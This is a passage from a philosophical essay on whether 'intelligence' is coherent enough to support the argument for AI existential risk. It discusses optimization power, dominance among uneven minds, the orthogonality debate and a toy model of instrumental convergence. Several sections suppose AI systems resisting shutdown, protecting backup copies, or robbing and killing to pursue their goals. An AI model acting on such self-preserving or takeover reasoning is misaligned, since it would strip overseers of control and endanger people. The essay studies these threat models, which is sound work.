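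### Inferring what an agent wants

An observer usually has to infer an agent's preferences from its behaviour, and could cheat by choosing preferences that fit whatever happened. For example, any particular sequence of 30 coin flips has about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring. After seeing one, someone could claim that a hidden mind had wanted exactly that sequence and had exerted 30 bits of optimization to get it. In a comment on *Optimization*, the economist Robin Hanson raised the more general worry that any behaviour might count as optimization unless something limits which preferences are plausible.

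Yudkowsky proposes attributing preferences to a system only if this improves predictions. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is must shorten the description of later events by more than the length of the statement itself. A coin's supposed wish for one particular sequence of 30 flips fails this test, because stating the wish takes as long as listing the flips. A coin that always lands heads does not need a wish either, since "it always lands heads" predicts just as well. Attributing a preference for winning to Deep Blue passes, because an opponent who cannot predict its next move can still predict that it will win.

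This works well for systems with a long record and stable aims, and Yudkowsky told Hanson that most things worth calling optimizers are like that. It helps less with the agents in the risk argument, whose aims may not be the ones their developers intended. Two systems could have identical records of answering questions well, one because it values good answers and the other only to gain wider access. Depending on which aim an observer assumed, they would predict different outcomes and calculate different amounts of optimization power from the same behaviour.

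### Dividing by resources

Optimization power depends on what an agent owns as well as on how well it thinks. Luke Muehlhauser (2011), in *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, imagines that Bill Gates gives him ten billion dollars. He could then achieve his goals in many more situations, but he doubts that anyone would call him more intelligent. Yudkowsky makes the reverse point about people who lose their limbs. They have less power to shape the world, but if they still manage to bend it to their wishes, they must be very intelligent. Both writers therefore divide by resources:

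$$\text{intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{resources used}}$$

They also use this division to answer the charge, made in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, that such definitions equate intelligence with power.

Evolution illustrates the purpose of the division. It produced every living species, so its optimization power is immense, and it can exploit any chain of cause and effect that influences reproduction. But it has to test its designs on real organisms, generation after generation, while an engineer can rule out most bad designs by thinking about them. In *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Yudkowsky puts evolution's intelligence at zero and argues that human engineers with 3.85 billion years and $10^{44}$ experiments would make products far superior to biology.

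Hanson objected that simply dividing bits by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely agreed, calling his own formula "handwaving". Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but Yudkowsky suspects that the second mind is better designed. A random search needs about a trillion tries to reach 40 bits and a trillion times as many to reach 80. Doubling the number of tries adds only one bit, so a mind that gets 40 more bits from twice the operations is using a much better method than random search.

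Resources also lack a common unit. Nobody knows how much computer memory is worth an hour of processor time, or how to value the memories someone draws on to write an essay. Market prices would provide a unit, but they reflect traders' judgement, so they could not help measure the intelligence of the whole economy.

In 2008, Yudkowsky concluded that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and some pairs cannot be ranked. This agrees with much of Kelly's point about measurement, but Yudkowsky's definition does not depend on a single scale.

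The risk argument probably doesn't need efficiency. An inefficient system that runs on several large data centres could do as much harm as an efficient one on a laptop. Yudkowsky recommends talking about optimization power directly when the subject is raw impact. In *Optimization* he calls the notion of a powerful optimization process "necessary and sufficient" for discussing whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale. He adds that if two equally intelligent agents compete, the wealthier one will usually win.

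Efficiency matters when a resource is scarce, and time is the resource that an AI's opponents can most easily restrict. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, one participant complained that exhaustive search, which tries every option, would get the highest possible score. Another replied that the score depends on the outcome achieved. If people are going to smash an AI within a year unless it produces something, an exhaustive search that takes longer than a year will achieve nothing. Efficiency would also help an agent that starts with very little and has to acquire everything else.

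### Bees, tigers and the chess computer on the floor

Yudkowsky explains the "cross-domain" part of his definition by comparing people with bees and beavers. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person who watches them can learn to build a dam and strengthen it by copying the honeycomb. Deep Blue resembles the bee, since it was superb at chess and could do nothing else.

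He then considers the remark that a tiger can eat you no matter how smart you are. An asteroid is more destructive than a tiger, but it does nothing to counter people who try to deflect it. A tiger does respond to its prey, following people who run and waiting under the tree if they climb one. But it can't counter a person who comes back with a tank or poisoned meat, because both are outside the domain in which it can learn.

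Kasparov had a similar option against Deep Blue, which examined hundreds of millions of moves per second and beat him under the rules of chess. If he had been free to win by any means, he could have kicked the computer off the table. This would have taken far less optimization than winning the game, and Deep Blue could not have stopped him because it had no model of the room.

The tiger and the chess computer both support the claim that an agent skilled in only one domain loses if its opponent can act outside that domain in a way the agent can neither foresee nor undo. This is why the risk argument requires ability in many domains. People can switch off a system that only plays chess, however well it plays. It would be harder to switch off a system that also understood power supplies, backup copies and the people with access to the switch. If it understood an important domain that people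 did not, they might be in the tiger's position.

A broad range of abilities does not guarantee victory, though. Yudkowsky admits that an untrained person thrown naked into a pit with a tiger may be in trouble. The person with the tank needed time to fetch it, and Kasparov needed to be in the same room as the computer. An AI system with gaps in its abilities would also be vulnerable, because people could look for the domain it handles worst and attack it there.

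The kick also shows that adding up bits does not predict who will win. Kasparov needed only a few bits, but he applied them to something all of Deep Blue's chess depended on. Assessing a possible conflict between people and an AI system requires knowing what each side can influence and whether the other side can reverse it, which a total score does not measure.

Yudkowsky's definition does not measure breadth. Counting domains would not solve this, because there is no rule for deciding whether chess and Go are one domain or two. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) suggests averaging optimization power over a standard set of preferences and environments, with a penalty for resource use. The average could give more weight to what matters for AI risk, such as doing science rather than painting abstract art, or acting in our solar system rather than inside a black hole. As with Legg and Hutter's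 measure, someone would still have to choose the weights.

Some comparisons of generality don't need a measure. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, from the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that generality is a matter of degree, and that human problem-solving is immensely more general than Deep Blue's without being universal. That comparison is easy because Deep Blue only plays chess. Two systems that are both broad, but in different domains, are much harder to compare.

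### Why "superoptimizer"

None of these definitions mentions consciousness, understanding or good character. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) thought that the word "intelligence" still suggests such traits to people. They cite psychological research in which laypeople associated intelligence with being creative, socially competent and careful, and considered it unlikely to go with dishonesty. In one study, Chinese participants also associated it with modesty and perseverance. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people expect an intelligent being to have other good qualities because they feel positively about intelligence.

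Specialists can make the same mistake. The AI researcher J. Storrs Hall suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm reply that machine intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human brains and societies that might explain the correlation. They replace the term "machine superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer", meaning a machine that is extremely good at reaching whatever goals it has, in many settings. If its goal is to maximise paperclips, this ability is no reason to expect it to be honest, listen to moral arguments or decide that it has made enough.

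The new word also makes some objections irrelevant. Muehlhauser's 2011 essay compares disputes about machine intelligence to the question of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it. The disagreement disappears once one person says "vibrations in the air" and the other says "an experience in a listener". Similarly, someone who thinks a mere mechanism cannot be intelligent can reserve "intelligent" for minds like ours and still consider whether a mechanism could steer events against human wishes. The objection that intelligence is a bundle of abilities also loses some force, because the risk argument doesn't depend on the word "intelligence".

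But "superoptimizer" suggests a machine that pushes one quantity as far as it will go. The definition requires only that the machine be good at reaching its goals, which might include goals it can complete or limits on how it pursues them. Great ability alone doesn't determine whether a machine will ever stop making paperclips, because that depends on its goals.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares now use simpler wording. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) describes intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it. It compares intelligence to an engine, which is anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. A rocket engine and a hamster in a wheel both do this, though their insides have almost nothing in common. The stock market predicts share prices and Stockfish steers chess games, and their workings are just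 as different. Like Legg and Hutter's definition, this one is therefore compatible with Minsky's view of the word.

Yudkowsky's definition separates prediction from steering because only prediction has a standard that is the same for everyone. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of a blue sky. If the score is the probability given to what actually happens, an honest forecast of 80% averages 0.68 while a false claim of certainty averages 0.8, so the rule rewards overconfidence. If the score is the logarithm of that probability, an honest forecast has the highest average score, and giving zero probability to something that happens brings an infinite penalty. The total logarithmic score is also the same whether the forecaster predicts the sky's colour and the wetness of the ground together or one after the other. As predictors improve under this rule, they converge on the same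 answers.

Agents that get better at steering do not converge in this way, because they may be steering toward different outcomes, as when two skilled generals fight on opposite sides. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from decision theory. Roughly, it implies that an agent that doesn't waste its opportunities behaves as if it had probabilities for what will happen and a utility function, a numerical scale of how much it values each outcome. Evidence can correct the probabilities, but the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent values. More training can therefore make an AI's predictions more accurate without making its goals better.

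A system built only to predict could still be harmful. Good predictions about physics require experiments, and a researcher who finds halfway through an experiment that it needs stronger magnets has to change the plan and get them. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that very good prediction involves steering too.

The 2025 wording leaves out bits and resources, and the basic definition no longer requires breadth, since Stockfish qualifies. "Prediction and steering" doesn't imply that a system has harmful goals or could defeat anyone, so the book needs separate arguments for both. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* nevertheless accuses the book of smuggling its conclusion into its definition of intelligence. The wording also doesn't provide a single scale, since even a predictor's total score depends on which questions someone chooses to ask.

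## Philosophical analysis: comparing uneven minds and keeping one meaning of intelligence

Every definition so far requires someone to choose weights, outcomes or questions before comparing two uneven minds on one scale. This creates two problems for the risk argument. Without a neutral scale, it might make no sense to say that an AI system is more intelligent than people. And if "intelligence" has several meanings, each step of the argument might be true only under a different meaning, in which case the conclusion would not follow.

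### Better at every component

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a 2017 post for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kelly had argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless. Felten took no position on the first claim but rejected the second. He used the example of playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, telling balls from strikes, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Felten needs no formula for combining these skills to know that every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at the job than he is, because each of them is better at every skill.

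This is dominance, the relation of doing at least as well everywhere and better somewhere. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of agents A and B on ability $i$, A dominates B when

$$a_i \ge b_i \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \text{and} \quad a_j > b_j \ \text{ for at least one } j$$

Neither agent P nor agent Q, from the discussion of Legg and Hutter's measure, dominates the other, and their order depended on the weights. A third agent, R, dominates both.

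| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | Total with weights 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.263 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.513 |
| R | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.738 | 0.644 |

Reversing the weights swaps P and Q but leaves R first. With weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, R's lead over P is $0.05w_1 + 0.5w_2 + 0.5w_3$, and its lead over Q is $0.45w_1 + 0.1w_2 + 0.1w_3$. Both leads are positive whenever all the weights are. But an agent that trails in one environment will fall behind if that environment has enough weight. An agent therefore comes first under every choice of weights exactly when it dominates the others.

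Dominance also holds under rules other than adding. Suppose the values are independent chances of success, and an agent has to succeed in all three environments. P does so 3.6% of the time, Q 18% and R about 47%. If each agent can instead pick the one environment that suits it best, the chances of success are 90% for P, 60% for Q and 95% for R. P and Q change places again, but R is first both times. Dominance doesn't need a common unit, since each ability can be measured on its own scale, such as ratings for chess and money raised for persuasion.

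A reader of Felten's post thought the analogy was too easy. Everyone roughly knows the component skills of a centre fielder, the reader wrote, but do we understand those of intelligence as well? We don't if the components are mental faculties. A list of tasks avoids much of this problem, because an observer can compare a machine with people at drafting contracts or finding software flaws without knowing which faculties either one uses. Someone still has to choose the tasks. But if one agent dominates another, adding a task can at most leave the two unranked. It can't reverse their order, because the first agent is still better at some task already on the list.

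Dominance is of limited use for comparing agents because it rarely holds across a long list of abilities. If two agents each had an even chance of leading at every ability, independently and without ties, one would dominate the other in a quarter of comparisons across three abilities, but in only one in 512 across ten. Real abilities are not independent, so dominance is more common than that, but a single exception still rules it out, as when humans fail to dominate squirrels because squirrels are better at dealing with acorns.

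Felten's reply therefore refutes Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless, but not his forecast that no single machine will do everything better than we do. Felten expected a long period in which machines lead at some things and people at others, with machines gradually overtaking us in one dimension after another. He also argued that a superintelligent machine only has to outperform us, and need not be like us or unlimited.

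### When each side leads somewhere

Most comparisons of intelligence don't require one mind to be better than the other at everything. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a writer who composes better music than his sister, while she writes better novels. Neither is obviously smarter. But if he is better at one thing and she is better at two thousand, Yudkowsky and Soares think it "a little silly" to insist that the two are equally smart.

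If all the gaps are equally large, the brother comes out ahead only when composing is given more weight than the other two thousand skills combined. Few people would defend such weights as a measure of general ability. But the count is weaker evidence than it appears, because someone could reach two thousand by listing every genre of novel separately. And in a contest, one skill can matter more than all the others. If Kasparov had kicked over the chess computer, his ability to kick would have mattered more than skill at chess. The example of the brother shows that one mind can sensibly be ranked above another without being better at everything, but not that the mind with the longer list of advantages ranks higher.

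Some critics argue that anyone who talks about smarter machines is a Platonist about intelligence, believing that a single essence lies behind all the different performances. The blogger Scott Alexander answered in 2023 by comparing intelligence with physical strength. A person can have powerful legs and a weak grip, but measures of strength tend to correlate, and people can use the word without believing in an essence of strength. He added that AI has advanced mostly through more data and computation, which help with many tasks at once.

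*Contra Alexander on the Bitter Lesson and IQ*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that AI models consist of several distinct functions, so people have to break up the concept of intelligence when they apply it to them. The models may well work this way, but distinct functions could still improve together if they all depend on the same computing power. Researchers have begun to measure whether they do. Alexander's answer does refute the charge of Platonism, but it doesn't settle close cases, since it is easy to say that a weightlifter is stronger than a toddler and much harder to rank a weightlifter against a rock climber.

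Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel think such close cases are typical of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, they define intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. This is nearly Legg and Hutter's informal definition, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that no one can use it to rank systems without making arbitrary choices. Producing a score requires sorting tasks into types, weighting the types, and deciding how heavily to penalize incompetence at something important. They write that one model built this way might rate a system at 3.56, while another about as plausible would give a very different figure.

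Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI "strange intelligence", a term that Schwitzgebel credited to Chilson, then his doctoral student, in *Strange Intelligence, Strange Philosophy* (2023). A strange intelligence combines superhuman skills and serious deficits in a pattern we don't see in people. An image classifier, for example, may recognise objects in a huge range of conditions and then take a strawberry for a toy poodle. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a blunder no human would make does not prove that the classifier is far below us, as it might if minds formed a single line. Optical illusions fool people just as absurdly, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence. They are equally cautious about success. Language models can beat the human average on IQ tests, but whatever those tests measure in people, they do not measure it in a system whose abilities go together differently.

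This is a good case against a neutral scale, and I think it does little harm to the risk argument.

Even if the choice of weights is arbitrary, some comparisons hold under almost any reasonable weighting. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that chess machines and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". Bostrom, whom they criticise, wrote in 2014 that the best AI system was "far below the human baseline on any reasonable metric" of general ability. Both statements rely on agreement among many measures, so neither requires any one measure to be the correct one. Only finer claims need a single scale, such as Bostrom's next claim that machines will at some point reach approximate parity with people. Without one, a system could go from being worse than people at most things to being better at most things without there being any fact about when it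 became their equal.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel also predict that people will keep some advantages as long as AI systems have a different architecture from ours. Their reason is weak. A different architecture makes a different pattern of strengths likely, but a system can be much worse at vision than at mathematics and still beat people at both.

They also don't offer the forecast as reassurance. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who describes "savant systems" that exceed people in some respects and fall short in others. Schneider warns that people may be caught off guard if they wait for a machine that acts just like us as a sign that superintelligence is near.

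When neither side dominates and reasonable measures disagree, we can still state what each answer depends on, such as the weight given to environment 1 in the case of P and Q. A specific task can then determine which weights to use, or whether to add scores at all. For example, a burglar who has to get past a lock, a dog and an alarm must succeed at all three, while one who can choose between a door and a window needs only the easier way in.

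The other side may also be a group. A team that sends P to environment 1 and Q to the other two scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. An agent that scores 0.6, 0.65 and 0.65 dominates Q but loses to the team in environment 1, whereas R beats the team everywhere. Similarly, a machine could be better than each person at most things and still have to compete with humanity's best specialist at every task.

### An intelligence explosion without a measure of intelligence

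The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines, goes back to a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good. Chollet disputed it, but many writers use it to explain how AI systems might quickly become far more capable than people. The idea seems to require a single quantity that grows explosively.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers replaces intelligence with two abilities, G and H. G amplifies itself, in that systems with more of it can build systems with still more. H is an ability that matters to people, such as doing science or making weapons. Chalmers suggests programming as a candidate for G and some specific reasoning ability for H.

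To make this exact, let $G(x)$ be system $x$'s score on the ability, and let $G'(x)$ be the highest score of any system that $x$ could build. People have to be able to build something better than themselves, so $G'$ must exceed $G$ for us. And for any two systems $a$ and $b$ in the line of successors, with $a$ the better of the two, the ability to build must grow at least in proportion:

$$\frac{G'(a)}{G'(b)} \ge \frac{G(a)}{G(b)}$$

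If people can build a system 10% better at programming than they are, that system can build one at least 10% better than itself, and so on. After 49 generations, the programming score has grown more than a hundredfold, unless a disaster, a shortage of resources or a lack of motivation interrupts the process. This growth requires each generation to improve by at least the same proportion as the last. If the gains were 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, halving each time, the score would never rise more than about 21% above its starting point.

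None of this affects H unless H is correlated with G. Chalmers requires only a loose correlation: for any level of H, there is some level of G above which every system of the relevant type has at least that much H. The argument now relies on this correlation for everything that the word "intelligence" used to cover. For the risk argument, H has to include whatever a system needs to overcome people, and Chalmers's list of capacities worth asking about includes the capacity "to take over the world". If H includes persuasion, strategy and practical knowledge of institutions, each of them has to increase with programming ability.

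A loose connection might also be too weak to matter. Suppose persuasiveness rose by one point each time programming ability doubled. This relationship would satisfy Chalmers's condition, but a gain of 20 points would take a millionfold improvement in programming. If persuasiveness had a ceiling, perhaps because people stop listening, the condition would fail once persuasiveness reached it.

Chalmers grants that correlations found in people may not hold in artificial systems, but his argument requires less than that. The correlation only has to hold within one type of system that someone can build, and G doesn't have to bring H directly, as long as it brings the ability to create systems that have H. For example, a brilliant programmer with no charm could write a charming program. For the risk argument, however, the system with G must also want to build the one with H, and the new system must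 share its aims or stay under its control, which is the same problem that people have with AI.

Chalmers calls the extent of these correlations a "substantive open question" and suspects that there are enough to make an intelligence explosion interesting. Replying to his commentators in *The Singularity: A Reply*, he wrote that his argument may depend largely on the assumption of proportional growth, and regretted that none of them had concentrated on it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett had objected that any measure of intelligence humans devise will centre on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something we care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. This is also a fair answer to Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that standards of general intelligence favour what our species does well. A human-centred standard is arbitrary as an account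 of minds in general, but people who want to know whether they could lose control have good reason to use one.

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and notes that Chalmers may not need it. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, he instead attacks the growth assumption on the grounds that good ideas tend to become harder to find. The number of drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, computer chips kept improving at their usual pace only because increased research spending offset an eighteenfold fall in research productivity.

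These figures show that proportional growth cannot be assumed. The chip example also shows that progress can continue as research gets harder if the supply of researchers grows fast enough, and AI systems that do research would add to that supply. The dispute is about rates, and it would be the same if intelligence were a single number.

The four-step risk argument does not include an intelligence explosion. If Chalmers's correlations were weak, capable agents might arrive more slowly or with larger gaps in their abilities, but developers could still build the missing abilities one at a time.

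### Whether "intelligence" changes its meaning

An argument fails if a key word means one thing in one premise and something else in another. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, bring this charge against the risk argument, which they reduce to two premises:

- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

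Together, the superintelligence and orthogonality premises are meant to show that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon accept both premises on their most charitable readings, but find that these readings use different meanings of intelligence. The superintelligence premise concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a higher level. The orthogonality premise concerns instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to whatever goals an agent has. They argue that treating instrumental intelligence as one part of general intelligence does not help, because orthogonality would then hold only for that part, while the machine in the superintelligence premise has the whole.

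They test whether either meaning could serve in both places. Suppose that "intelligence" means general intelligence throughout. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life. A mind that greatly exceeds ours should be able to do the same. Müller and Cannon see four ways to resist this conclusion:

- Intelligent agents are unable to reflect on their goals.
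- They are able to, but would not do it.
- They would reflect, but would never revise their goals as a result.
- They would revise their goals, but would not act on the new ones.

Müller and Cannon reject all four because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. This shows that a generally intelligent agent can do these things, but not that every such agent would. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so one possible mind that keeps its bizarre goal is enough to make it true.

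This answer leaves defenders open to an objection, however. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend the thesis as a bare possibility and then rely on it as if it made hostile AI likely. The objection is fair when someone leaves out the further premise that Tarsney calls alignment difficulty.

Müller and Cannon then consider the argument with "intelligence" meaning instrumental intelligence throughout. They point out that programs such as AlphaZero are already superhuman at finding winning moves in board games but pose no threat. Their scope, like Deep Blue's, is limited to the game. To become dangerous, such a program would have to recognize that electricity, computing power and human opponents also affect its results. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who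 has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The risk argument needs something like the general. But they ask why a machine that can widen its view that far would stop before it saw the relevance of reflecting on its goals.

Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved Go program. Risk theorists expect it to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that stabbing a person hurts and should be avoided for that reason. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to expect the first set of thoughts but not the second.

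They consider two further assumptions that might save the argument. One is that no goal is better than any other, so reflection could not reveal a better one. They object that those who warn of existential risk have neither stated nor defended this relativist assumption. The other is that a machine might see what is right but lack any motivation to do it. They object that this raises hard questions of its own, including whether a machine without motivation would be a threat.

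They find no sound argument for existential risk from superintelligence, but they accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people design or use it badly. They also acknowledge that they may have made a mistake. Cannon presented the paper on LessWrong, in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, hoping readers would find what the two of them had missed.

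### Häggström's reply

Within months, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) replied in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Every aspect of intelligence he can think of could serve some goal, so he sees no reason to treat general intelligence as a different thing. This includes the ability to reason about ethics, since an agent that has to deal with people will do better if it can predict what they will consider fair.

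He agrees with Müller and Cannon that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, because people can. He also agrees that it would act on whatever goals it ended up with, since an AI's goal is what it acts to achieve. He considers it an open question how often the machine would reflect on its final goal, and says this may depend on its design. He disagrees with them about whether it would revise its goals, because, as Bostrom points out, an agent judges a change of goal by its current goal. A machine that wants paperclips would usually refuse to switch to preserving ecosystems, because the switch would mean fewer paperclips.

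Häggström allows exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine and every paperclip it finds, but offer to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, the size of a mountain, if the machine adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. The machine would then give up its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

His answer about AlphaGo+++ depends on two senses in which a thought can be accessible. A superintelligent Go player could certainly consider whether killing everyone has negative utility. Whether it would conclude that it does depends on whether that is true, because greater intelligence makes false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, less accessible. If "negative utility" means fewer games won, and the killing changes nothing else, then the killing has zero utility for the Go player.

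Häggström has the stronger case on whether the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence". The line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary has a principle behind it, because widening the frame in search of means is a different activity from judging ends, even if people often do both at once. Searching for means involves finding facts that affect the goal, and the off switch affects whether the program wins. The program could also use the fact that stabbing hurts to predict how people will react, but that fact alone does not give it a reason to care. Con artists, for example, understand that their victims will suffer and deceive them anyway.

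Müller and Cannon's case also conflicts with the objection that intelligence is a bundle of abilities. They infer from a machine's other powers that it would reflect on its goals and revise them as people do. But if a machine can be strong in some abilities and weak in others in unfamiliar ways, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue, it might excel at planning and persuasion and hardly ever question its aims. The same premise also creates a problem for defenders of the risk argument, as the example of the molecule designer that overlooks its off switch showed. Häggström himself treats intelligence as multidimensional. By an increase in intelligence he means dominance, which is a gain in at least one dimension and a loss in none.

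### Moral realism and fixed goals

Häggström's paperclip machine compares goals by counting paperclips, but he allows that there might be a standard of value that does not depend on what anyone wants. He argues that such a standard could save us only if three things were true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Without the third condition, a machine could learn that killing everyone is objectively wrong and still pursue its original goal, such as playing Go.

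Philosophers dispute all three. Chalmers describes a similar disagreement between David Hume, who thought that a perfectly rational being could have any values at all, and Immanuel Kant, who thought that a fully rational being would be moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings this kind of rationality with it, an intelligence explosion would also be a "morality explosion". Chalmers leans towards Hume but is not certain. Häggström is sceptical that all three claims are true, and admits that if they are, most of his reasoning about fixed goals fails.

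Even then people might not be safe, because the true morality might not favour them. In an example Häggström takes from Bostrom, pleasure is the only thing of value, so a moral machine would have reason to convert all available matter, including our brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon also think there is a case for human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they do not advocate it. Häggström concludes that the tall order lowers the probability of catastrophe without bringing it to zero. This is enough for the risk argument to stand, but it does not show how large the risk is.

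Other possibilities lie between complete freedom of goals and a single true morality. Häggström credits Stuart Armstrong with suggesting that an agent might revise its goal as it reflects and eventually settle on one of several stable goals. Developers would then have to work out which starting goals lead to which stable ones, and choose a starting goal that leads to an acceptable one.

A more immediate weakness is Häggström's assumption that the machine has one fixed final goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not realise that preserving ecosystems is better, and switch. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had all along been to maximise paperclips only until it found something worthier. By this reasoning, no agent could count as having abandoned its final goal for a better one, so the claim that final goals are stable is nearly true by definition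 and predicts little about actual systems. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular.

The paperclip-counting argument applies only to machines that already judge every option, including changes to themselves, by one settled standard. A system with several competing aims might give some up on reflection, as people do. Chalmers observes that discussions of AI tend to assume a design in which goals are independent of reasoning. He adds that it is not obvious that all AI systems will have this design, or that humans do.

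## Theorems and formal models: what instrumental convergence requires

Several researchers have tried to prove some version of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals call for many of the same means. Their models help in assessing Kelly's objection because each model has to specify what the agent can do, so a reader can remove one ability at a time and check whether the result still holds.

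### From drives to instrumental reasons

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In his argument, a system that seeks some goal has reason to model its own operation and improve itself, which leads it to clarify its goals and express them as a utility function. It will then usually protect that function from modification and itself from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro allowed for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

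Bostrom built on this work in *The Superintelligent Will* but found the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, but nobody calls that a drive. He defined intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which leaves out much of what people usually call intelligence, such as wit or a good memory for faces. The paper says that agents will converge if they have "a sufficient level of intelligence". Under his definition, this need only mean enough skill at predicting and planning to see which means would serve the goal, although the phrase may suggest a point on a scale.

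Bostrom lists five things that many agents would have reason to pursue: survival, keeping their final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Each is worth pursuing only under certain conditions. Survival matters to an agent whose goal extends into the future, but a program that can make exact copies of itself may not care what happens to any one copy. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence. Intelligence can also stop being useful, as it does for the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Resources are worth little to an agent without the technology to use them, or to one whose rivals have already taken everything in reach. With the right technology and no rivals, even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check its count repeatedly.

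These conditions suggest that instrumental convergence depends on four components:

- **Stable goals.** The agent expects to want later roughly what it wants now.
- **A causal model.** It knows which of its actions lead to which results, including what happens if someone switches it off.
- **Foresight.** It takes later results into account when it chooses what to do now.
- **Options within reach.** It can actually bring about several different results if it stays in operation.

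### A toy model

An invented example shows what each component contributes. An agent has two buttons. "Stay on" lets it choose later among outcomes A, B and C. "Shut down" leads to outcome D, which is whatever happens without the agent. Each outcome has a random value between 0 and 1, drawn independently with every value equally likely, and the agent wants the outcome with the highest value.

Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best one, and the agent can reach three of them only by staying on. It therefore prefers to stay on in 3 of 4 cases, even though its goals place no value on survival itself.

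Without foresight, the agent compares only the immediate effects of the buttons, such as a green light and a red one. If the values it places on those effects are also random, it prefers each button half the time. The result is the same if the agent has foresight but no causal model, because it knows that outcomes will follow but not which button leads to which.

Suppose instead that the agent's goals are unstable, and that its values for the outcomes will be replaced with random ones after it presses "stay on". Its later self will then pick an outcome that is random by the agent's present standards. Staying on is therefore worth the average of the agent's present values for A, B and C, which is as likely to be below its value for D as above it.

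| What the agent has | Chance that it prefers to stay on |
|---|---|
| All four components | 3 in 4 |
| No foresight | 1 in 2 |
| No causal model | 1 in 2 |
| Goals that change at random | 1 in 2 |
| Only two of A, B and C within reach | 2 in 3 |
| Only one of A, B and C within reach | 1 in 2 |

This calculation doesn't use an overall score for intelligence. The agent could be bad at poetry, vision and chess and still prefer to stay on in 3 of 4 cases, since it has to look only one step ahead. An agent that is very good at all three could lack this preference because, like the molecule designer mentioned earlier, it never connects the off switch with its plans.

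Staying on is free in this version, but a real agent might have to overcome people who want to switch it off. If the attempt costs $c$ on the same scale as the values, the share of cases in which the agent prefers to make it is

$$\frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}$$

If the agent loses 0.25 by trying, this falls to almost exactly one half. The chance of success matters too. If the agent loses just 0.05 by trying but succeeds one time in ten, trying is worthwhile only when the best of A, B and C beats D by more than 0.5, which happens in about 27% of cases. An agent that is bad at resisting shutdown therefore has less reason to try, unless it loses nothing by trying.

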